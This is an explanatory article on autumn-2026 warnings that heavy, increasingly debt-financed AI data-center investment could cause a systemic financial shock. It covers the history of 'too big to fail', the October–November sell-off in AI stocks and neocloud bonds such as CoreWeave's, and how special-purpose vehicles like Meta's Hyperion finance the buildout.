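# Warnings of a systemic shock from AI investment, and the argument that AI is too big to fail (autumn 2026)

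## What do "systemic shock" and "too big to fail" mean?

Technology companies are spending very large sums on data centers, which house the specialized chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on, and are borrowing a growing share of the money. In the autumn of 2026 investors sold off the shares and bonds of many companies tied to this buildout. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) named an AI-driven market correction as one of three leading risks to financial stability. That month the market strategist Ed Yardeni (2026) argued in *Yes, AI Is Too Big To Fail* that the AI bubble would deflate without bursting. "Systemic risk" and "too big to fail" both come from banking, and people do not always mean the same thing when they apply these terms to AI.

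The IMF is an organization of 191 countries that monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, belongs to the world's main central banks and acts as their bank and research center. A financial stability report is a central bank's regular survey of the weak points in its financial system and how well it would hold up under strain. The IMF publishes a worldwide version twice a year.

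The foreword to the IMF's April 2026 edition describes the report's task as "not to predict the next shock" but to make sure that policymakers understand the vulnerabilities a shock would act on. At the time, the IMF placed heavy investment in AI among the vulnerabilities that were growing but perhaps less urgent.

### A fall in prices, a slump and a crisis

Systemic risk is the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system will disrupt financial services, such as lending and payments, in a way that could seriously hurt the rest of the economy. A systemic shock is an event that sets off such a disruption. This standard definition of systemic risk comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), a paper for the G20 governments by the IMF, the BIS and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial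 regulators across countries. A sharp rise in the cost of credit counts as a disruption, even if credit is still available. The original trouble can also start outside finance, so disappointing revenue at AI companies could qualify.

A footnote in the same paper narrows this definition considerably. A collapse in an asset's price can make people poorer, cut their spending and hurt the economy, but it is systemic only if it also disrupts a financial service. Reports on AI often confuse three events that are distinct under this rule.

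A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer. Some of them spend less, and companies raise less money when they issue new shares, but nobody has defaulted and banks operate normally. In an investment slump, companies cut their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power supply), suppliers lose orders and people lose jobs. In a financial crisis, lenders cut lending even to creditworthy borrowers. At the height of the 2007–2009 crisis, market participants were unwilling to engage in even routine transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023).

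These events can happen separately. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value and investment in telecoms slumped, but the recession of 2001 was mild and American banks withstood it. In 2008, share prices, investment and lending fell together.

Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank), relied on this distinction in October 2025. In Axios' *SF Fed's Mary Daly says AI bubble not immediate risk* (2025), she cautioned against "thinking all bubbles are financial". She said the spending came from big, stable companies that could afford it, and that the country would keep something productive even if investors lost money. Ten months later she was a little less relaxed, saying in Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) that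 the growing use of borrowing might be an issue. She wanted the Fed to track "what could go wrong that would tip this over".

Borrowing connects the three events. If AI shares fall, companies may build less. If they do, some of the firms that borrowed to supply or house them cannot repay. If enough loans go bad, lenders have less to lend to anyone, including borrowers with no connection to AI. None of these steps is automatic, and how far the damage spreads depends on a few factors that can amplify it.

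### How a loss grows

The simplest amplifier is leverage, which means investing with borrowed money. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own borrows $300 and buys $400 of AI shares. Its lender allows at most $3 of debt for each $1 of the fund's own money, so the fund is already at the limit when prices fall by 10%.

| | Shares held | Debt | Fund's own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $400 | $300 | $100 |
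| Prices fall 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 |
| The fund sells $120 of shares and repays debt | $240 | $180 | $60 |
| The selling pushes prices down another 5% | $228 | $180 | $48 |
| The fund sells $36 more | $192 | $144 | $48 |

The fund has to sell after the first fall because its remaining $60 of own money allows only $180 of debt. If the limit is *k* dollars of debt per dollar of the fund's own money, each dollar of loss forces *k* dollars of sales. Here *k* is 3, so a $40 loss leads to $120 of selling when prices have already fallen. After both falls the fund has lost 52% of its money. A fund that had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost 14.5% and would not have had to sell anything. If prices had dropped by 25% at the outset, the borrowing fund would have had nothing left, and its lender would have borne the loss from any further fall.

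Something close to this happened in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fund had grown to $45 billion in capital by concentrating its bets on memory chips and data centers, and it reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, as Roytburg (2026) recounted in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. Some of the chip stocks it favored fell by 30%. Its banks demanded more collateral (a margin call), the fund sold shares to meet the demand, and the sales pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting it would have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the week to a bank run.

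The fund survived because the investment firm Citadel bought most of its publicly traded holdings, at more than 10% below the market price, and the fund used the cash to pay off its lenders. It ended the month down 67%. Semafor compared the episode with the 2021 collapse of Archegos, another investment firm that had made concentrated bets with borrowed money. In that case, lenders that moved too slowly, including Credit Suisse, were left with the losses.

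Losses also spread when many investors own the same assets. The trading firm Jane Street had a stake in Situational Awareness and AI investments of its own, and in July it lost roughly $15 billion, its first losing month in about a decade. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributed part of the loss to the stake and part to bets on Asian shares. A partner at the firm wrote that it then reduced risk in other strategies too, which is how a loss on AI can spread to unrelated markets. The chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* distinguishes a "domino" model of systemic risk from a "tsunami" model. July's losses involved both on a modest scale, spreading between firms through the money they owed one another and hitting firms with the same exposure at once, whether or not they had dealings with one another.

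July was not a systemic event by the 2009 definition, though, because credit kept flowing. Situational Awareness repaid its banks, and Jane Street, which was having a record year despite the loss, sold $14.6 billion of new bonds in August. But that outcome depended on a buyer with a lot of cash being ready to deal overnight, and there might not be one in a larger sell-off with several funds in the same position.

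The remaining amplifier is maturity mismatch, where a borrower's debts fall due before its assets pay out. Such a borrower can fail even if its assets are good, because it must keep finding new lenders to replace the old ones. Banks routinely have this mismatch, and it brought down the bank that made the phrase "too big to fail" famous.

### From Continental Illinois to Dodd-Frank

Continental Illinois, in Chicago, was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. It grew quickly in the late 1970s by lending to businesses, notably oil and gas companies, and it bought about $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Many of Penn Square's loans proved nearly worthless. Illinois law did not let banks open branches, so Continental had few ordinary savers and borrowed heavily in the money markets. Insured deposits made up only about 15% of what it owed, according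 to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. In May 1984, amid rumors of bankruptcy, the bank lost about 30% of its funding in ten days.

Sixteen large banks put together a $4.5 billion loan, but the run continued. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally insured deposits up to $100,000, then promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, whatever the amount. In July, after failing to find a buyer for the bank, it took an 80% stake in the parent company. Regulators feared for at least 180 other banks with substantial exposure to Continental. Researchers have since debated how real the danger was, and the share prices of other banks at the time give only weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread.

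At a congressional hearing that autumn, Representative Stewart McKinney remarked, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." The name stuck, though the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* suggests that "too big to liquidate" would have been more accurate, since in important ways Continental did fail. Its shareholders were nearly wiped out and its top managers lost their jobs, but the people who had lent it money lost nothing.

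Most of the 2008 rescues protected creditors while shareholders took heavy losses. The Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy the investment bank Bear Stearns for $10 a share, when the shares had traded above $170 the year before. Bear's creditors lost nothing. The Fed lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, the government took a stake of nearly 80%, and AIG paid its trading partners in full. Shareholders in the big banks that took capital from the Treasury did somewhat better because they kept their shares, though Citigroup's shares lost most of their value. Lehman Brothers got no rescue, and its bankruptcy that September froze much of the credit system. Officials were trying to keep lending and payments going, and they protected creditors because frightened creditors could stop both.

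Critics of the Continental rescue had already warned that such rescues create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when one expects someone else to bear the loss. Wiping out shareholders and firing managers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the effect runs largely through the lenders. A lender who expects the government to cover any losses has little reason to examine the borrower closely or charge much for risk. The owners can then borrow cheaply to make bigger bets, and they keep the winnings if the bets succeed.

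Congress has tried twice to make such rescues rarer. A 1991 law requires the FDIC to get agreement from the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president, before it protects uninsured creditors to preserve financial stability. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a federal process for winding up large financial firms, tightened supervision of those firms and made large banks write "living wills", plans for their own orderly closure. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* explains that regulators can order a bank to sell businesses if they do not find its plan credible. Even so, the FDIC again covered some uninsured depositors when several banks failed in 2023, so lenders have some reason to doubt that governments will keep to such rules in a panic.

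### What people mean when they say it of AI

Some people who call AI too big to fail mean that the companies behind it are too large and profitable to collapse. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, came close to this view in August 2026, when he told Reuters that he was not very worried about the borrowing for now because the borrowers had high earnings. This argument relies on the companies' income and does not assume a rescue. It applies far better to Microsoft or Alphabet than to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had yet to turn a profit in November 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal column quoted in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI Becoming 'Too Big to Fail'?*.

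Others mean that AI is too important for its private backers to abandon. OpenAI had more than $1 trillion of spending promises outstanding in December 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) judged it so central to the AI economy that its troubles could put other companies and investors at significant risk. Suppliers and shareholders exposed to that risk have a strong motive to put in more money, but they may not have enough. Continental's sixteen banks also had a strong motive to save it, but their $4.5 billion was not enough.

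In the sense closest to McKinney's, "too big to fail" means that the government could not let AI companies fail because the harm would be too great. Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, used the phrase this way in an August 2026 speech, when he asked whether the industry was "becoming another too big to fail". He worried that a chain of commitments ties data centers to energy providers and to the communities they serve, so trouble at one point could spread to the rest. AI is too big to fail in this sense only if its collapse would do grave harm beyond the industry and the government would be willing and legally able to prevent it.

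Yardeni combines these last two meanings. He expects the "Godfathers" of AI and "their protectors in the government" to step in if some borrowers fail. The difference matters to shareholders. Private backers may put in money to protect their own stakes, which may also benefit other shareholders. If the government acted as it did with Continental and AIG, it would protect the lenders and leave shareholders with very little.

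## What happened to AI stocks and data-center debt in October and November 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, trouble that began with interest rates cost AI shareholders trillions of dollars and left lenders to the weaker data-center companies with heavy paper losses. The debt of the strongest technology companies held up, at least through October.

### Borrowing gets more expensive

On September 16 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* attributed the increase to inflation driven by soaring energy prices. All twelve voting members of the rate-setting committee supported the increase (Federal Reserve, 2026). By late September the yield on the 10-year Treasury, the US government bond used as a benchmark for other long-term borrowing, had passed 5.1%.

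A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid, so the yield rises when the price falls. A company that borrows pays roughly the Treasury yield plus a credit spread, the extra interest lenders charge for the risk of not being repaid. When Treasury yields rise, new debt costs more even for a company whose prospects haven't changed. A firm with large profits can put off borrowing, but a developer halfway through building a data center usually can't.

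The debt market showed strain before the stock market did. CleanSpark had to offer investors big concessions to raise money in September, even though it is developing a data center for Meta, one of the world's richest companies, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Later that month, investors began to worry again about Oracle, the established software company that has borrowed heavily to build and lease data centers. In *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, Peck (2026) said Oracle's difficulties mattered beyond the company because AI investment was driving much of US economic growth.

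Stock investors were still buying. On October 6 the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record.

### CoreWeave and the mid-October rout

A week later, investors' worries centered on CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, which buys Nvidia's chips largely with borrowed money and rents out the computing power. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported that the company planned capital expenditure of $35 billion to $39 billion in 2026, and that analysts expected nearly $13 billion in revenue and a loss of $2.13 billion. Because its planned spending was almost three times its expected revenue, CoreWeave depended on investors' willingness to keep lending.

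Investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily on October 13 and 14, and its shares fell about 15.5% on the second day. By the end of that week, bonds it had issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and Reuters put the yield on an April issue above 16%. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) gives a price below 80 cents on the dollar. A buyer who paid face value that spring was down by more than a fifth within about six months, before interest. Treasuries yielded around 5%, so lenders wanted about ten percentage points more to hold CoreWeave's debt.

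Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out if a company fails to repay its debts. By October 15, a swap on CoreWeave cost around 1,000 basis points (10% of the insured debt) a year, or about $1 million to insure $10 million. Reuters said this price implied a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years, up from about 30% a year before.

That percentage depends on how much lenders are assumed to lose in a default. If the yearly premium is *s* and lenders would lose a share *L* of their money, the premium breaks even when the yearly rate of default is *s* divided by *L*. The chance of a default within five years is then 1 − e^(−5s/L). With *s* at 10% and *L* at 50%, that chance is 63%. With *L* at 60%, the same premium implies 57%. Both numbers probably overstate the chance of default, because sellers of the insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

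EconoTimes puts CoreWeave's debt at $35.6 billion, the company's own figure for June 30, while Reuters put it at around $50 billion in October. CoreWeave may have borrowed more over the summer, or Reuters may have used a wider definition of debt.

*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) called the immediate cause of the October 14 falls "tough to pinpoint". Its best candidate was a report that morning showing higher inflation than expected, which briefly pushed the 10-year Treasury yield above 5.30%. There was also other bad news. The IMF had published its warning the day before, and several companies had postponed listing their shares, including Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by Nvidia. The research firm Gartner estimated that operators of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy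 return, but projected that they would receive only $3.6 trillion.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally", and he pointed investors to the company's backlog of signed deals. A backlog gives lenders some reassurance, but its value depends on whether the customers can pay.

Treasury yields rose on the morning of October 14 but had fallen back by the evening. The next day the 10-year yield fell another 0.09 percentage points to 5.10%, even though two inflation reports had come in high. Phillips and Peck read the reversal as a flight to safety, with nervous investors moving money into government bonds. Yardeni thought investors were also lowering their forecasts for economic growth, because an AI slowdown would remove one of its main sources. Both readings can be right, but the second is more worrying because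 it means bond investors were allowing for a slump in investment as well as a fall in share prices. Lower Treasury yields did little for CoreWeave, because its own spread had grown by far more than those yields fell.

The selling was worse in parts of Asia. South Korea's stock market had its biggest weekly fall in 18 years, Japan's lost 5.4% in a week, and Indonesia's dropped 11.6% on Friday, October 16, its worst day in 28 years. *IMF警告AI投资泡沫风险 呼吁全球合作稳增长* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, attributed the falls to expectations of higher US interest rates and uncertainty about the AI investment cycle. The AI explanation fits Indonesia less well than South Korea and Japan, which make many of the chips and machines that go into data centers. In Indonesia, the prospect of higher US rates probably mattered more, because higher rates tend to pull money out of emerging markets.

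### Lenders start to discriminate

By late October, lenders were distinguishing between AI companies rather than turning against AI as a whole. *Is AI Useless?* (Yardeni, 2026) reported that spreads on the biggest technology companies' debt had not broadly surged and that investors treated these companies almost like governments ("proxy sovereigns"), while the more indebted companies that build and run data centers had to pay much more to borrow. According to *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026), David Lebovitz of JPMorgan also saw investors' "blind enthusiasm for all things AI" giving way to judgments about particular companies and how they financed themselves.

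The weaker companies, data-center developers and neoclouds, had sold $37 billion of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) for US data centers in 2026, more than four times the total for 2025, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here's Why* (2026). That is small next to the more than $700 billion that the American technology giants were expected to spend on the buildout that year, but it leaves out bank loans and private credit, which the weaker companies also use.

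Oracle sits between the two groups. S&P Global rates it BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. By the start of November its shares had lost half their value in a year, and much of the remaining value depended on one customer, OpenAI, which had placed orders of about $300 billion.

Those details come from *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026), an alarmed essay by a Boston University economist. It also describes a fall in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, in the last days of October. Alphabet reported that it had invested another $51 billion in AI in three months and planned to invest more. Over the next two days its shares fell 13%, wiping out about $500 billion in market value. Hardly anyone doubted that Alphabet could repay its debts. But shareholders need the $51 billion to earn a good return, while lenders need only repayment with interest, so shareholders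 can think a company reckless even when lenders think it safe.

Intel's shares also fell, by more than 25% in early trading on October 30. October ended without a lasting recovery, with the Nasdaq 8% below its record.

### The falls of November

The next big drop had a more obvious trigger. Democrats swept the midterm elections in early November, and investors feared the party would slow data-center construction. Chip and data-center shares fell on November 4, while the hyperscalers held up. On November 5 nearly everything connected with AI fell. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, its worst day since the tariff shock of April 2025, and closed at 24,315, almost 12% below its October record. The Nasdaq 100, which holds the biggest companies in the wider index, lost $2.5 trillion in market value that day, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).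 The main index of chip stocks fell 12%, while Amazon and Alphabet each fell only 2.2%.

The election explains the timing of the fall well, but not all of it. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* cited high valuations as well as the risk to construction. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) stressed that higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller firms to raise money. The neoclouds' share prices support that view. CoreWeave and its rival Nebius had lost at least half their value since October 6, and only a small part of that came from their falls of 10% and 15% on November 5.

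The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record 1,267.9 basis points. Assuming, as before, that lenders lose half their money in a default, that implies a 72% chance of default within five years. The cost for Intel's debt also reached a record, but at 149.7 basis points, which implies a chance of about 14%.

A week later, Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, resigned amid a scandal over a relationship with a woman whom US officials have accused of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia designs most of the chips used in the buildout. Its shares fell 13% on November 12, bringing the week's loss to about $800 billion, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). Other technology stocks also sank that day but quickly rebounded. Both the Nasdaq and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose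 over the week, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026).

On Friday, November 20, the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. It was the index's seventh straight daily loss, its longest such run since the pandemic began in 2020. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28%, erasing its gains for the year, and Nvidia fell 14%. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 was briefly more than 20% below its high, the usual definition of a bear market. The bank BNP Paribas saw "panic selling", according to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*.

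Reports from that day don't agree on one cause. Inquisitr relayed the familiar concern that companies might never earn enough to justify the cost of AI infrastructure. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* appeared with a video that described the sell-off as following a record-breaking share listing by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Other coverage focused on the vacancy at Nvidia. Counting back seven trading days from November 20 gives November 12, the day investors learned of Huang's resignation, so the vacancy seems likely to have played some part.

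The following Monday, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and the company's shares rose 31% in a day. CoreWeave rose 22%, the Nasdaq 100 about 6% and the S&P 500 4.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). President Trump said he had secured the deal. He told CNBC that the stock market's reaction to the resignation had "probably" influenced him, but he put more weight on the long-term benefit of having Huang in charge.

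Much of the November fall, then, was a reaction to who ran Nvidia. That is reassuring about data-center finances but less so about the market, since a single appointment moved one company's value by more than $900 billion. James St. Aubin, an investment manager quoted in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026), pointed out that Huang's return "doesn't answer the big questions investors were grappling with".

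The rally continued to the end of the month. Yardeni (2026), *Tug-of-War*, reports that the S&P 500 fell 11.6% from October 6 to November 20, then rose 7.1% by December 1. For all of November, the S&P 500 lost 3.1%, the Nasdaq 3.8%, and chip stocks 11.7%.

### December 4

AI shares fell again on Friday, December 4. The Nasdaq lost 2.37% and closed at 24,187, slightly below its level after the November 5 crash. Nvidia fell 7.8% and CoreWeave about 12%, and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years.

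This time the accounts differ over which news mattered more. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) led with a report that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) focused more on OpenAI, whose revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter.

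Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within one day's trading in Tokyo. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributed the swing partly to the revenue report, which is some evidence that the OpenAI news affected share prices by itself. The OpenAI news also matters more for lenders than a late filing, which may turn out to be a passing embarrassment, because OpenAI's revenue is supposed to pay for the computing power that companies like Oracle have borrowed to provide.

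Treasury yields fell again as investors sought safety, with the 10-year closing at 5.02%. The government had also reported that morning that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, which made a long series of rate increases look less likely. Traders still put the chance of another quarter-point rise the following week at roughly 95%. After two months of turmoil, the 10-year yield was only about a tenth of a point below its late-September level, so weaker borrowers had received very little relief.

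### What broke and what held

The market's fall most clearly hurt new share listings. Firmus pulled back from its planned offering, and other companies postponed theirs. Some analysts had wondered whether the fall would affect the timing of Anthropic's offering, but it went ahead in November and set a record, so investors were still willing to put very large sums into an AI company they liked.

Bond buyers also became choosier but didn't withdraw altogether. CleanSpark's September deal went through on expensive terms, and reports of the sell-off focus more on bonds that fell in price after they were sold than on sales that failed. At a yield of 15%, though, a company may decide not to try selling bonds. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors were taking "a dim view of speculative borrowing" that companies would later have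 to refinance at punishing rates. CoreWeave's interest payments on the bonds it has already sold don't change when their price falls, so the greater danger for the company is in raising the new money it needs to keep building.

Construction had not visibly stopped. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects run by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Straits Times. UBS analysts forecast that political opposition could pause construction and put at risk about 30% of the US data-center capacity expected in 2028. Construction was one of the few encouraging areas in the weak jobs report for November, which suggests that an investment slump was not already under way. However, jobs data would be slow to show a slump because builders usually finish what they have started.

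The December 4 reports from Xinhua, The Straits Times and Associated Press describe falling share prices at CoreWeave and Oracle but mention no missed payments by either company. They also mention no failing bank and no fund forced to sell everything, as Situational Awareness was in July. More stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, and homebuilders' shares gained on hopes of cheaper mortgages. There was little sign that companies unconnected with AI were struggling to borrow.

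The neoclouds did face a sharp rise in the cost of credit, which the 2009 definition counts as a disruption. The rise had not spread to borrowers in general, so the autumn's events can be described as a fall in share prices combined with a credit squeeze on one industry's weaker firms. That judgment covers only losses reflected in market prices. CoreWeave's bonds trade every day, so their price fell within hours. Many other data-center loans are held by funds and insurers that seldom sell them, and losses on those can take months to appear.

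## Who pays for the data centers, and who would bear the losses?

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centers mainly with cash from their businesses. Much of the money still comes from that cash, but the spending now exceeds it. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are the five biggest hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build and run data centers. Their combined capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projected a total above $800 billion for 2026. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, wrote the paper for a September conference at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization.

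Capital expenditure of $800 billion would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow, the cash left after running costs, for the first time in a full year. The largest American technology firms' quarterly capital expenditure passed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2025, according to *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

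Companies borrow before their cash runs out because they also pay dividends, buy back shares and keep reserves. According to IESE Insight, a business school's journal, the hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, over three times their average for the previous five years. Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers and related infrastructure borrowers would issue $400 billion of debt in 2026, roughly ten times the 2024 figure. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?*, which relays that forecast, notes that Alphabet and Oracle together issued nearly $60 billion of debt in February.

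The IMF calculates that the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies judge unlikely to default) rose from under 1% to about 10% in two years. Other estimates are higher because they measure different things. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies about 18% for 2026, or $400 billion out of $2.25 trillion, but it includes the infrastructure borrowers. IESE Insight's estimate of roughly 30% covers all AI-related debt and compares it with net supply, which is new bonds minus the ones that companies repay. Many companies sell bonds mostly to replace old ones, so an industry that is adding debt has a much larger share of net supply than of all new bonds.

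Someone who buys an Alphabet bond has a claim on all of Alphabet. If one of its data centers never earns back its cost, Alphabet can still pay the interest from its advertising revenue, and the shareholders take the loss. Lenders have much less protection when the borrower owns only a single data center, and much of the newer debt is owed by such borrowers.

### The $10.3 trillion scenario

In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, investment in American AI infrastructure totals $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032. The estimate starts from one campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 American households. The campus costs roughly $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. The building accounts for $2.2 billion of that, extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion and computing equipment for $5.6 billion.

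In the scenario, 183 gigawatts of new capacity open by 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, this would cost about $7.5 trillion. The remaining $2.8 trillion covers work done by 2032 on projects that open later. The model also includes 227 gigawatts that are never finished, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*. That is 43% of all the capacity in the model, so Van Nieuwerburgh is not simply adding up developers' announcements. The total is still sensitive to its assumptions, and his March draft put it at $8.2 trillion.

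The $10.3 trillion averages 3.63% of GDP a year. Investment in American railroads averaged 2.24% between 1870 and 1890, and investment in telecoms and fiber averaged 1.10% between 1996 and 2003. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that the historical figures were compiled on different bases and that the railroad figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock.

That omission matters a lot because a data center's closest equivalent to rolling stock is its computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of the cost. Without that equipment, the AI figure drops to around 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure. This like-for-like comparison weakens the claim that AI is the largest buildout in American history. But investors still have to pay for the chips, so 3.63% is the relevant figure for them.

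To earn a 10% return, the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years, or about 9% of GDP, according to the paper as reported by Brown (2026) in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*. A 10% return on $10.3 trillion is only about $1 trillion a year. Most of the rest would presumably cover electricity, other running costs and replacing equipment as it ages. The $3.7 trillion is more than 70 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in November.

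Even over a shorter period, the hyperscalers can't cover the cost alone. Morgan Stanley projects nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, and Fortune (2026) reports that $1.5 trillion of it must come from outside investors.

### A data center that does its own borrowing

Much of the outside money comes through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate companies set up to own an asset and borrow against it. A technology company, the sponsor, starts the project and usually keeps a minority stake, while an investment fund buys the rest. The SPV borrows most of the construction cost, then repays its lenders with the rent the technology company pays for the finished building.

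Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Meta's Hyperion campus, and the March draft of the paper goes through the contracts in detail. The project will have about two gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. Meta, which at first owned all of it, sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. (Private credit means loans that investment funds and insurers make directly, without a bank or a public bond sale.) In October 2025 the joint venture, named Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in what was then the largest single issue of investment-grade debt sold by a company in the United States.

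The lenders wanted decades of steady rent, but Meta wanted to be able to leave because nobody knows what kind of data center it will need in 2040. They compromised on five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029, when the campus should open, to 2049, when the bonds fall due. At each renewal date, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. If it does, the owners put that part up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the sale price falls below a minimum fixed in the contract. This promise, called a residual-value guarantee, let Standard & Poor's rate the debt A+, one notch below Meta itself.

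Under American accounting rules, neither the future leases nor the guarantee appears as a liability on Meta's balance sheet, even though Meta will have to honor one or the other. The practice is widespread. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was off their balance sheets.

Beignet's debt yields 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest will total more than $5 billion over the life of the deal, a cost passed on to Meta through the rent. He thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it more like a software business than a builder of infrastructure, and a large debt on its books could hurt its share price and credit rating.

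Debt covers about 90% of the Hyperion project's cost, while Meta's own debt ratio was 25% at the end of 2025, measured against the book value of its equity. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks debt typically covers 70% to 80% of the cost of buildings and power infrastructure across the industry. The hyperscalers' accounts alone therefore understate how much debt the buildout carries.

Critics see a repeat of the years before 2008, when banks also kept risky assets in separate vehicles. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion piece about Hyperion, says the lesson of that period has been forgotten in the AI boom. The comparison is fair in that the guarantee can make the sponsor bear losses that barely showed in its accounts. But many of the banks' vehicles borrowed for weeks or months at a time, and they failed when lenders stopped renewing the loans. Hyperion's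 bonds run for about 24 years, so its lenders can't suddenly demand their money back. The main risk is that the tenant leaves on one of the dates when it is allowed to.

### What happens if the tenant leaves

In an illustration with invented round numbers, an SPV builds a data center, without the chips, for $10 billion. The tenant puts in $0.2 billion as a minority owner, a fund puts in $0.8 billion, and lenders provide the other $9 billion at 6.5% for 20 years. The rent covers the SPV's payments to the lenders, which are about $820 million a year. After four years the SPV still owes about $8 billion. The tenant has guaranteed that the building will be worth at least that much if the tenant leaves.

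| After four years | Tenant pays under the guarantee | Lenders lose | Owners get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant leaves and the building sells for $9 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion |
| The tenant leaves and the building sells for $5 billion | $3 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| The same sale, but the tenant is bankrupt and can't pay | Nothing | $3 billion | Nothing |

If the tenant renews, the payments continue and nobody loses money. If it leaves in a good market, a buyer takes over and everyone is repaid. If it leaves in a bad market, the owners lose their $1 billion and the tenant's shareholders bear the next $3 billion of losses. The lenders are safe as long as the tenant can pay, so they have in effect lent to the tenant, with the building as extra security.

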